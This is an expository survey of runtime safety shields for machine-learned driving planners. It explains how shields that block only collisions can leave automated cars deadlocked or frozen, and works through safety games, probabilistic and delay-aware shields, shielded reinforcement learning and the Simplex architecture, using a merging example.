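# Runtime safety shields for learned planners and deadlock in autonomous driving

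## Learned planners, shields and what counts as deadlock

A runtime safety shield is software in an automated vehicle that checks each command from the driving program before it reaches the steering, throttle or brakes, and overrides any command that could lead to a collision. Engineers use shields mainly with machine-learned driving programs, because nobody can tell by reading such a program what it will do in every situation. Work on shields draws on control theory, the mathematics of governing machines by feedback, and on formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with proofs about programs. Shields have a characteristic weakness in dense traffic. A car can obey a rule against collisions by standing still, so a shield that enforces only that rule may leave it standing.

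### The planner and the limits of testing

An automated car carries cameras, and often radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). Software turns their readings into motion, and the planner is the part that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. A learned planner is one that developers create by training. They usually train it by imitation, adjusting a neural network until its output resembles the driving of people or of an expert program in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, which is less common for driving, the program tries out actions in simulation and learns to choose those that earn a higher numerical reward.

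Learned planners produce different kinds of output. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists steering and throttle values, waypoints (positions for the car to reach in turn), whole trajectories, probability distributions over trajectories, and discrete action tokens like those language models produce. Trajectories have become the dominant form. This suits a shield, which can compare a trajectory with the map and with the predicted positions of other vehicles. A shield can check much less from a steering angle alone, because the car's path also depends on its speed and on later commands.

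Developers test planners heavily and learn from the tests, but the tests cannot establish that a planner will never cause a collision. The easiest method replays recorded drives and measures how far the planner's trajectory lies from the one the human driver took. The planner's errors don't change what happens next in the replay, so this method misses how they compound on the road. A car that drifts half a metre from the line a human would have taken reaches positions that are rare in the training data, where the next error tends to be larger. Simulations in which the planner controls the car do expose this problem, but their sensor data and other drivers are artificial. Guan and colleagues also cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark on which strong planners performed much worse when the testers changed the conditions of otherwise matching scenes.

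The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. If each of ten cars at a junction has five possible moves, the moves combine in nearly ten million ways, even with the road layout and starting positions fixed. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, consider exhaustive coverage infeasible for this reason and instead search for scenarios in which automated cars block each other. Their results suggest that the number found depends heavily on the search method. In one simulator, with the same two driving systems under test, their method found about 188 such scenarios, while the best of the methods they compared it with found about 59. A clean test record may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a safe planner.

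### What a shield does

A shield checks each command from the planner without judging whether the planner is reliable in general. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning and described two positions for the shield. It can come before the planner and provide a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the planner and correct any unsafe selection. In a car whose planner outputs trajectories, the second arrangement puts the shield between the planner and the low-level controller that converts a trajectory into steering, throttle and brake signals.

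This arrangement is attractive because the shield can treat the planner as a black box. The neural network may have millions of parameters and change with every software update, but the proof concerns only the shield, which is small, and its model of how cars move. However, the shield's position alone does not make its check independent of the planner. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a filter can reproduce the planner's error if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. The survey also distinguishes three terms: a shield rejects or replaces a command, a safety filter alters it as little as possible, and runtime assurance switches to a trusted backup controller. Since a car can get stuck under any of these, "shield" refers to all three here.

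A little notation helps. Let *x* be the state: the positions, headings and speeds of the car and of the vehicles around it. Let *p* be the action that the planner proposes, *b* the action that the backup manoeuvre prescribes, and *u* the action that the car carries out. Let *S* be the safe set. The shield then works like this:

*u* = *p*, if *p* keeps the state inside *S*;
*u* = *b*, otherwise.

An intervention is any moment when *u* differs from *p*. The backup manoeuvre *b* is a simple action that engineers have verified in advance, usually braking to a stop. Some shields replace *p* with the nearest safe action instead of *b*.

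The safe set *S* is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on the mathematics, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) require every state in *S* to obey the safety rule and to allow some course of action that keeps the car in *S* from then on. A car driving straight at a wall at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so *S* consists of the states in which its distance *d* from the wall is at least *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², that distance is 6.25 m. A car 5 m from the wall at that speed has hit nothing yet but is already outside *S*, because no action can prevent a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, where the shield has to act long before anything abnormal is visible.

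In the tutorial's terms, a shield has three parts: a fallback policy (here the backup manoeuvre), a monitor that checks the proposal, and a scheme for intervening. Wang and colleagues state that if the car starts in a set of states within which the fallback can keep it for ever, and the shield rejects every proposal that fails the check, the car stays safe indefinitely. This guarantee depends on *b* being available at every moment, so the car is always one step from a manoeuvre that normally ends with it stopped.

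How often the shield falls back on that manoeuvre depends on its conservatism, meaning how much safe behaviour it forbids. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines the least restrictive filter as one that intervenes only when the planner's command would leave no safe future. Practical shields intervene earlier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares them by mapping the states in which each leaves the planner's command unchanged. The smaller that region is, the more often the shield uses the backup manoeuvre.

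### Safety properties and progress properties

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, any violation can be identified from a finite portion of the drive, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo it. Examples are "the car never hits another vehicle" and "the car never enters an intersection on red".

A progress property, which computer scientists call liveness, requires that something good eventually happens. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, illustrate safety and progress with a warehouse robot that should not drop its parcel and should eventually deliver it. For a car, the good thing might be clearing a junction. No finite record can show that the car has violated this requirement, because a car that has stood at the junction for ten minutes might still clear it in the eleventh.

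This difference creates a problem for a shield, because it checks commands one at a time. It can block a command that would take the car out of the safe set, but no single brake command makes arrival impossible, though an endless series of them means the car never arrives. If engineers add a deadline, such as 60 seconds to clear the junction, a finite record can show a violation. But the shield then needs a model of traffic accurate enough to predict which commands still leave time to meet the deadline. Anand and colleagues note that shields which act on an already trained planner have so far focused mainly on safety.

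### How a correct shield can strand a car

A shield can be entirely correct even if the car deadlocks and never reaches its destination. The shield's rule forbids only collisions, and a car that stands still usually satisfies it.

The claim that the rule forbids only collisions is a harmless simplification. Alshiekh and colleagues also mention rules about keeping to the correct lane, stopping at red lights and observing the speed limit, but these are prohibitions too, and a car stopped in its lane breaks none of them. A rule that required movement would make stopping a violation. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues includes such a rule for its example vehicle, which drives on a small race track and must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so stopping counts as a failure just as leaving the track does. This minimum speed is reasonable on a race track, but on a public road it would forbid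 waiting at a red light.

In the wall example, the claim about standing still follows from the formula. When *v* = 0, the required distance is zero, so every stopped state short of the wall lies in *S*, and continued braking keeps the car in *S* indefinitely. But the wall is stationary, so the claim still needs testing with moving traffic.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines the condition under which braking as hard as possible is safe for a car turning across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and mentions accelerating out of the junction as another possible response. A car that brakes early enough stops short of the oncoming vehicle's path, but one that brakes late stops in the middle of it, which may itself cause a crash. A shield that treats every standstill as safe therefore includes unsafe states in its safe set.

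The answer is less clear when the car stops in a motorway lane. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, and there is no room to swerve, they will collide. This would violate a shield rule of "no collision", but may well not violate "no collision that the car causes", since the law tends to make the vehicle behind responsible for keeping its distance. When an automated car can no longer drive, it must seek a standstill that regulators call a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is not necessarily a safe state, only the one with the least risk in the circumstances.

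The claim holds even when the stopped car is blocking a fire engine, because there is no collision. The harm comes from the delay, which the rule doesn't cover. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping is not equivalent to safety. They draw on public incident records, including one of a robotaxi that obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin.

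So a stationary car satisfies a collision-only rule in most places where it might stop, but not where another vehicle cannot avoid hitting it. The argument holds if there is even one place where the car can safely stand still and does not set off again.

Shields intervene sparingly by design, so a competent planner will often get a stopped car moving again. But the car can remain stuck if the planner's output depends only on the present state, as it does for many trained networks, and the surrounding traffic stays much the same. The planner proposes *p*, the shield rejects it and applies *b*, and *b* keeps a stationary car where it is. The state is then unchanged, so the planner proposes *p* again. Neither component has malfunctioned, but the cycle continues until something outside it changes, such as a gap opening in the traffic.

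*MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a planning method for several robots at once, adds separate terms that reward progress because deadlocks can remain after the safety constraints are in place. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars at a junction without signals, where separate overrides can prevent a crash but leave each car waiting for the other. It proposes a shield in a roadside unit that monitors all the cars together, and it counts deadlock and stalling as hazards alongside collisions. Both papers are evidence that the failure is possible and that engineers expect it, but not of how often shielded cars stall on real roads.

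### Deadlock and the things that resemble it

A car or group of cars is in deadlock when, under its own control rules, it stays stopped short of its goal even though a safe way forward exists. Many stationary cars are not in deadlock, because they have no safe way forward or will soon take the one they have.

A car at a red light is the clearest example of lawful waiting. Even if the junction is empty, the law requires the car to wait, and it will go when the light changes. If it is still there well into the green phase with a clear road ahead, the wait has some other cause. Automatic monitors distinguish the two cases by where the car stops and for how long. *Argus* (2025), a safety system for a single car, registers stalling as soon as the car comes nearly to rest outside the zone of a stop signal, so a car that pauses for a pedestrian counts as stalling. This may be acceptable for an alarm,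 but it is far too broad as a definition of deadlock. The *CoSafe* design of Wang and colleagues requires the car to stay below 0.1 m/s throughout a window of time.

Waiting is also lawful when the light is green but the queue on the far side reaches back to the junction, and a careful driver stays behind the line. If drivers on all four approaches enter anyway, the head of each queue blocks the path of the next, and the result is gridlock. Experienced human drivers in place of the programs would be just as stuck until someone at the back reversed. No single car has a safe way forward, so the fault lies in how the cars got there, and a better shield could not free any of them at that point.

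Two cars that each yield to the other are a different case. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one automated car is going straight on and another is turning left across its path. Each stops to let the other go first. Either could drive off safely if the other stayed put, but neither does. The paper describes this with a wait-for graph, a diagram with a point for every car and an arrow from each stopped car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle, the cars are in deadlock. *A-DRIVE* (2022) lists places where such waits arise, including four-way junctions, merging points, single-track lanes and construction zones, and notes that somebody has to break the tie or back off. Human drivers get stuck in the same way, but usually one of them loses patience and goes.

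The circle test works well for groups of cars, but it can miss a single blocked car. If a car is stuck at the end of an entry lane while an unbroken stream of traffic drives past, the arrows form no circle because the cars in the stream aren't waiting for anyone. The stalling test in *CoSafe* also misses this car because it covers only cars that aren't waiting for another vehicle. Read literally, then, both definitions can exclude a car that a shield holds back beside moving traffic. For this reason, the definition above refers to a safe way forward rather than a circle.

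In livelock, cars keep moving but make no progress, as when two cars repeatedly edge forward and brake at the same time. To guard against this, *CoSafe* stores its program's decision about which of two cars yields and keeps it for the following time steps, so that the order does not flip back and forth. A minimum speed is a poor remedy for standing still because a vehicle can meet it without making progress. The vehicle on the race track, for example, may turn at up to π/3 radians per second. At 0.1 m/s, it could circle forever on a radius of about 10 cm, staying within every limit in the rules but never completing a lap.

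Freezing means stopping because the planner or the shield classes every forward path as unsafe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem when it results from pessimism about other people's movements in a crowd. The classification can be right, since a car with pedestrians on all sides should stay where it is. When the classification is wrong and persists, freezing leads to deadlock, but a freeze that lasts two seconds is only a hesitation. Deadlock can also occur without freezing. The two polite cars, for example, each stop because of a rule about yielding, although neither has found every path unsafe.

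Slowness is the hardest condition to distinguish from deadlock. A car that takes 90 seconds to find a gap does make progress, but an observer who leaves after 60 seconds can't tell it from a deadlocked one. The progress property has no deadline, so anyone who wants to count deadlocks has to choose one, along with a speed below which a car counts as stationary. Cheng and colleagues suggest 0.01 m/s, a tenth of the value in *CoSafe*. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because a creeping car can count as deadlocked in one study and not in another.

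A car waiting for a remote operator is a borderline case of deadlock. Under the European rules that Kröger and Brettin review, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator on board or at a distance, have confirmed that the cause is gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before the car resumes. If the obstacle has cleared but the car is still waiting for an operator, it fits the definition of deadlock, because a safe way forward exists and the car's own rules do not allow it to proceed. Unlike the other deadlocks, this one has a designed way out, but it depends on the operator and the radio link. Kröger and Brettin list the loss of that link among the reasons a car may have stopped in the first place.

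### The running example: merging into a dense lane

One merging scene will serve throughout as a test of different shields. Merging is a standard task in this field. Wang and colleagues evaluated *CoSafe* on InterDrive, a simulated benchmark in which 20 of the 46 routes involve vehicles that merge into the same lane.

An automated car, 5 m long, drives along an entry lane that runs beside a main road for 150 m and ends at a barrier. The adjoining lane of the main road is full of traffic moving steadily at 10 m/s (36 km/h). These vehicles are also 5 m long and keep about 15 m between them, so one passes any given point every two seconds. If the car merged into the middle of a gap at the same speed, it would have 5 m free in front and 5 m behind.

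There are no traffic lights, and vehicles on the main road have priority. Some of their drivers will slow down to let the car in and others will close the gap, but nothing visible from outside shows in advance which they will do. More cars are approaching behind it in the entry lane.

The state *x* consists of the position and speed of the automated car and of the vehicles near it. The action *u* is the automated car's acceleration and steering. The safety property is that the car never touches another vehicle or the barrier. The progress property is that it is eventually in the main lane, moving with the traffic.

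## Shields computed from a model of traffic, and learning under them

A shield for the merging car must distinguish states in the safe set *S* from those outside it. A braking formula is enough for a car facing a wall, but no short formula covers all the ways other drivers might move and react. One solution is to write a simplified model of the traffic and have a computer find *S* by exhaustive search. Bloem and others proposed computing shields automatically in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Later work extended it to uncertain traffic and late sensor data. Most of the experiments described here date from 2017 to 2023 and took place in arcade games, grid worlds and driving simulators.

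### The safety game

The method treats driving as a game between the car and the environment, meaning everything the car does not control. In each round, the car chooses an action and the environment makes a move, such as braking or accelerating another vehicle. Together these determine the next state. The car wins if the game never reaches a collision. The search assumes that the environment always makes the worst move for the car that the model permits, although real drivers rarely try to cause a crash.

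The computation begins with all the states in which there is no collision. It deletes every state in which the car has no action that keeps it inside the set whatever the environment does. Each deletion may remove the last way out of some other state, so the computer checks the remaining states again and repeats this until a pass deletes nothing:

*W*₀ = all states without a collision;
*W*ₙ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₙ with at least one action that leads back into *W*ₙ after every possible move of the environment.

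The number of states is finite, so the process ends. The remaining states, called the winning region, serve as the safe set *S*.

The search often finds limits that nobody entered by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that must hold less than 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

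Once the computer has found *S*, building the shield is easy. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a state in *S*. It can run before the planner and give it a list of these actions, or run after the planner and replace any unlisted action with a fixed one from the list. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the planner submit several actions in order of preference, so that the shield can take the first safe one and stay closer to the planner's preference.

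The difficulty is the number of states. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, modelled two cars approaching an intersection, each with 51 possible positions and 21 possible speeds. That makes about 1.1 million combinations, and a third car would raise the number to 1.2 billion. The merging car has to consider the vehicles in front of and behind the gap, so its game has at least three cars.

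### A crossing that the car may never enter

A much smaller game shows how an exact computation can leave a car stuck. The car drives on a road divided into cells, and vehicles on another road also use one of these, the crossing cell. In each step the car chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells, which can differ from its previous speed by at most 1, and moves that many cells. A vehicle on the other road may then occupy the crossing cell. If it does, the two collide if the car's move ended in that cell or jumped over it.

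Let *d* be the number of cells the car must advance to reach the crossing cell, so that *d* = 1 directly in front of it. The first pass deletes a single state, *d* = 1 at speed 2. The car can slow only to speed 1 in the next step, which takes it into the crossing cell. Every other state in front of the crossing survives. At *d* = 2 and speed 2, for example, the car can slow to 1 and then to 0. The second pass deletes nothing, so the computation is finished. These are the speeds that the shield allows for the next step:

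| Distance *d* to the crossing | Previous speed 0 | Previous speed 1 | Previous speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | state deleted |

A car directly in front of the crossing may choose only speed 0, and the same row applies in the next step. It can therefore never enter the crossing cell, even if the other road has been empty for an hour. The car is in deadlock because the shield blocks a safe way forward.

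The computation is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action such a shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model exists in which the action could lead to a violation no matter what the car did afterwards. The crossing shield meets this standard too. But the standard is relative to the model, and this model lets a vehicle appear in the cell at any moment, so a shield that interferes as little as possible in the model can still be very conservative on the street.

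The same proof includes the statement that the shield "cannot deadlock", which means only that the list of allowed actions is never empty. At the crossing, the list always contains speed 0, so the shield meets this definition even though the car stands still forever.

A better model of the traffic removes the freeze. Suppose the car can see along the other road, and a visible gap means that no vehicle will reach the crossing cell during the coming step. The state now includes whether a gap is visible. When one is, the shield can allow speed 1 at *d* = 1, because the car enters the cell during the empty step and moves on in the next, before another vehicle arrives. If another gap always comes, however long the car has waited, a planner that proposes to go at every opportunity will get across.

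Both parts of the assumption are necessary. If gaps recur but the car can't see them in advance, the model still allows a vehicle to arrive just as the car enters, so the shield forbids entry. If gaps are visible but need not recur, the model allows an endless stream of traffic. The order of moves matters for a similar reason. Alshiekh and colleagues have the environment move first in each round. If the crossing vehicle moved first and the car could see the result, the car could enter whenever the cell stayed empty.

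The guarantee holds only as long as the assumption does. If a vehicle speeds into a gap that should have stayed empty, the proof no longer covers the car. The rules of Alshiekh and colleagues' game count the car as the winner once the environment departs from the model, because the shield has to work only where the model holds.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A gap helps only a car that uses it, and the list of allowed speeds still includes 0. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied shields that must avoid bad states and also keep the goal reachable. Such a shield blocks actions that lead into dead ends, from which the car could no longer reach its goal safely. (Control engineers call a supervisor with a similar property nonblocking.)

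Even this shield cannot force the car to arrive, as Carr and colleagues state. They prove that the car will arrive if its planner is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A planner that chooses at random from the allowed actions is fair. The theorem does not cover a network that always gives the same output in the same state, unless that output happens to be the right one. It also does not limit how many steps the journey takes.

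In the merging scene, the end of the entry lane is a dead end if no driver on the main road makes room. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 5 seconds and 25 m to reach 10 m/s. The vehicle behind the gap covers 50 m in that time, so it gains 25 m on the merging car, which is more than the length of the gap. A shield that forbids only collisions lets the car roll up to the barrier and stop there, but one that also keeps the goal reachable would make it wait further back, with at least 25 m of lane left for accelerating and another 6.25 m for stopping if the gap closes. However, if the model lets every driver close every gap, no state meets this requirement and the computation returns an empty set.

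### Handing control back

Other work limits how long an intervention lasts. A *k*-stabilizing shield corrects a wrong action and returns control to the planner within *k* steps. An action is wrong if the environment could force a violation after it. For many systems, no such shield exists for any *k*, because the environment can prolong the dangerous situation indefinitely. Admissible shields are a weaker alternative. They achieve the smallest possible *k* in states where a limit exists, and elsewhere they choose the correction that could end soonest if the environment cooperates.

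A small *k* does not get a car moving. At the crossing without visible gaps, the shield returns control to the planner after one step, but the planner's next attempt to enter is a new wrong action that starts a new count. The car therefore never leaves, even though each intervention is as short as possible.

A shield that deviates from the planner as little as possible also cannot enforce arrival, because no single stop makes arrival impossible. Designers have therefore tried to preserve progress instead, so that if the planner alone would eventually reach the goal, the corrected behaviour should reach it too. Some designs forbid loops of states.

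### Shields that accept a small risk

The safety game does not account for how likely events are, so a vehicle that appears at the crossing once a year restricts the car as much as one that appears every minute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) replaces the worst-case opponent with a model that gives a probability to each move of the other agents, based on observations of their behaviour.

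For each action *a*, their program computes a risk *r*(*a*). This is the lowest probability of a violation that the controlled agent can still achieve after taking *a*, if it makes the best possible choices from then on. Let *r*\* be the risk of the safest action available. The shield allows *a* if

δ · *r*(*a*) ≤ *r*\*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5 the shield allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues made the threshold relative because in some situations every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could then leave the agent with no allowed action at all.

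At the crossing, the car can choose speed 0, which carries no risk in the model, so *r*\* = 0. Under the formula, any δ above zero then blocks every action with any risk, so the probabilistic shield behaves just like the worst-case one in the state where the car gets stuck.

A fixed limit on risk, such as 0.5%, works better here. If another vehicle occupies the crossing cell in one step out of 1,000, the risk of entering is 0.1% and the car may go. If one occupies it in one step out of 20, the risk is 5% and the car has to wait for better evidence of a gap.

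Jansen and colleagues expected that their shield might delay the task. They suggest lowering δ when progress stalls and restoring it once progress resumes. At the crossing, lowering δ would have no effect until it reached zero, when the shield would allow every action.

Their tests used the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse with fork-lift trucks. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learning program won 84% of its training games with a shield and 4% without. In the largest, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. A car whose shield has a short horizon could similarly take a series of allowed steps into a position where all its options are bad.

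Computing the shield in advance took about six hours for the largest maze. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute the risks during operation, only for states that the agent may soon reach. They give no upper limit on how long a calculation takes, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result. On a road, slow computation would be another cause of cars standing still.

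### Shields that receive late information

Cameras, radio links and computers all introduce delay, so a shield works from out-of-date information. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the largest expected delay into the safety game. Their shield records the actions it has already committed to, computes every state that the other road users could have reached since the last observation, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In the crossing example, if the shield's information is one step old, the car needs a gap that lasts at least two steps.

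The shields were tested in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, on a version of its standard driving program altered to drive more recklessly. In one scenario, the car and another vehicle approached an intersection without signals, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other driver braked or accelerated. Each step of delay corresponded to half a second. The shields prevented collisions in every case tested. With longer delays, the car braked earlier and for longer in total. The shield also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it prepared for worst-case behaviour that did not occur. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the same CARLA experiments and also describes earlier interventions as the delay grows.

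The driving results are plots of speed and braking, without a count of interventions. Counts are available for a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child who chases it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the number of interventions over 2,000 steps rose from about 91 to 122, and the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8. These figures suggest that delay reduces progress, but they do not show how much it would reduce a car's progress.

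A second CARLA scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, shows how much the wording of the safety rule matters. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defined a state as unsafe if the car was moving faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. Under this rule the car may always creep forward at 2 m/s or less, so the shield never has to keep it stopped. But the rule also allows the car to hit a pedestrian at that speed.

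In the pedestrian scenario, the simulated car also occasionally entered a state for which the computed shield allowed no action, because the model rounded positions and speeds to a grid, but no violation followed. By design, the model also overstated how fast vehicles accelerate and understated how hard they brake, which leaves a margin for such errors but makes the shield more conservative.

### Training a planner under a shield

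Engineers can also run a shield while the planner is still learning. This matters mainly for reinforcement learning, where the planner learns by trial and error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that guarantee safety both during and after training, and sorts them by how they handle unsafe actions.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the planner chooses. Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.5 to going, 0.3 to creeping forward and 0.2 to stopping, and going is unsafe. The mask sets the probability of going to zero and scales the other two up to 0.6 and 0.4. Replacement lets the planner choose from all actions, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, either at random or by a fixed rule such as braking. Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the nearest safe action, so if the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the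 car might accelerate at 0.7 m/s² instead.

These methods change the experience the planner learns from. Under projection, every unsafe proposal ends at the edge of the safe range, so the planner gets far more experience with actions at that edge than with actions inside the range. Replacing unsafe proposals with a fixed fallback gives it a lot of practice with the fallback. Masking works poorly if the shield can verify only a few actions, because the planner has little to compare. When no gap is visible at the crossing, the mask allows only speed 0, so the planner gets no experience of crossing.

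Engineers also have to decide how an intervention affects the reward. They can credit the result to the action the planner proposed or to the one the car carried out. They can also subtract a penalty each time the shield intervenes.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small four-rotor aircraft steady. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. None of the shielded programs violated the safety rule, while the unshielded ones kept violating it even after their performance had levelled off. In the aircraft task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions. Penalizing interventions raised the reward further and made them rarer.

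These results may not carry over to traffic, because both tasks reward the machine for staying at a fixed point, so a method that caused freezing would do no harm. On a road, a penalty for interventions could even encourage freezing. If the planner loses reward whenever the shield blocks an attempt to enter the crossing, it can avoid the loss by proposing to stand still. Interventions then fall to zero because the car doesn't move. We can therefore learn little about a driving planner from a low intervention count unless we also know the arrival times.

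Of the 47 works in the survey, 18 concern automated driving, and Krasowski and colleagues mark only two of those as including physical experiments. One used an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale model race car.

The early driving test by Alshiekh and colleagues could not have revealed freezing either, because the car could not stop and there was no other traffic to wait for. The simulated car moved three pixels per step and learned to circle a block in an image of 480 by 480 pixels, while its shield kept it from hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

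Alshiekh and colleagues explain why a planner trained under a shield may still need it after training. If unsafe proposals bring no penalty, the planner has no reason to avoid them, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. If they do bring a penalty, the planner will probably make fewer of them, but it is not guaranteed to stop.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether policies trained under a shield stay safe without it. Könighofer and colleagues trained policies to play a two-player version of the computer game SNAKE. In most of their experiments, policies trained under a shield behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one, even when blocked actions brought a penalty. Carr and colleagues found that their policies stayed safe when the shield was phased out. They recommend phasing it out where the shield is overly cautious and a violation would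 be unfortunate rather than dangerous. A collision is dangerous, so a car needs its shield after training too, along with any excess caution the shield brings.

### Freezing without a shield

A planner can learn to stand still even without a shield, so removing the shield would not guarantee that the car moves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left at an intersection without signals, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. The unshielded planner received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty for a collision, which they varied between 1 and 5. In some runs they also gave it a small penalty for each action. With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting position.

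Their shield allowed an action only if the car, with the best driving from then on, would still have a probability above a fixed limit of 0.9999 of reaching the goal without a collision. If no action met the limit, the car took the safest one. Although the rule is based on reaching the goal, it does not force the car to move. Waiting one more step hardly reduces the chance of arriving later, so the shield can allow the car to wait at every step.

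The shielded cars arrived nonetheless. Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each method, with these results for the scene with both a car and a pedestrian:

| Method | Collisions | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learned planner without a shield | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Learned planner with a shield | 0% | 28.5 |

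Choosing actions at random reached the goal slowly but without collisions, which fits the later theorem about fair planners. Learning under the shield cut the time by two thirds. The shielded planner took about six more steps than the unshielded one, but it was faster in a simpler scene with only a pedestrian, at 17.2 steps against 22.7. With no collisions in 10,000 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and the limit itself permits 1 in 10,000. The test was also much easier than driving on a main road with dense traffic, because there was never more than one other car.

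Expected reward may explain why the high collision penalty kept the unshielded car in place. Suppose an attempt to cross ends in a collision with probability *q*. Ignoring the small penalty for each action, the expected reward is (1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 1 − 6*q* for crossing and 0 for staying put. Crossing is therefore better only if *q* is below one in six. With a collision penalty of 1, the threshold rises to one half.

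A trained planner collides in about 1% of attempts, so crossing would be well worth it even at the higher penalty. Early in training, however, the car drives almost at random and may collide far more often, so staying put looks better. A planner that settles on staying put gets no practice at crossing and never learns how safe crossing could become. The shielded planner avoided this problem because it had no collisions during training, so its reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly.

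## Shields that switch to a backup manoeuvre

An exhaustive search for the safe set becomes impractical once several cars share the road, but a shield can work without that search. Before each of the planner's commands, it can check whether the backup manoeuvre would still work after the command, and switch to the backup if it would not. The states from which the backup works serve as the safe set *S*. The shield does not have to list them, because it tests only the states the car is about to enter. This *S* is usually smaller than the one a full search would find, since a car may have ways to stay safe other than its backup.

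### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this kind of switching the Simplex architecture, and they used it before anyone applied it to learned planners. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system is running. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 1998 conference paper by Seto, Krogh and others on such updates. Engineers then faced much the same problem as they do with learned planners today, because they expected a new controller to perform better but could not rule out faults in it.

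Simplex combines an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and decision logic that monitors the system and selects which controller to use. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. Engineers have verified that the baseline controller keeps the system safe, though it is simpler and usually performs less well. In an automated car, the learned planner is the advanced controller and the backup manoeuvre is the baseline.

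The decision logic has to switch to the baseline controller before the system reaches a state which that controller can't handle. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls an action unrecoverable if it would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the baseline controller is not guaranteed to keep the system safe. The decision logic switches when the advanced controller proposes such an action.

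Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, note that the safety proof can treat the advanced controller as a black box, as with other shields. But in the original design, engineers must trust both the baseline controller and the decision logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a variant in which the baseline controller may be unverified or even wrong, because the decision logic checks that controller's plans during operation.

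*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, an early example of such a shield for a learned driving controller, built for changing lanes. Chen and colleagues trained the advanced controller by reinforcement learning. The baseline controller uses velocity obstacles, which means it works out which velocities would lead to a collision if the other vehicles kept theirs, and picks one that would not. A verified mode manager switches between the two. Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that the car always stayed safe, without losing control performance, even when the learned controller strayed towards danger.

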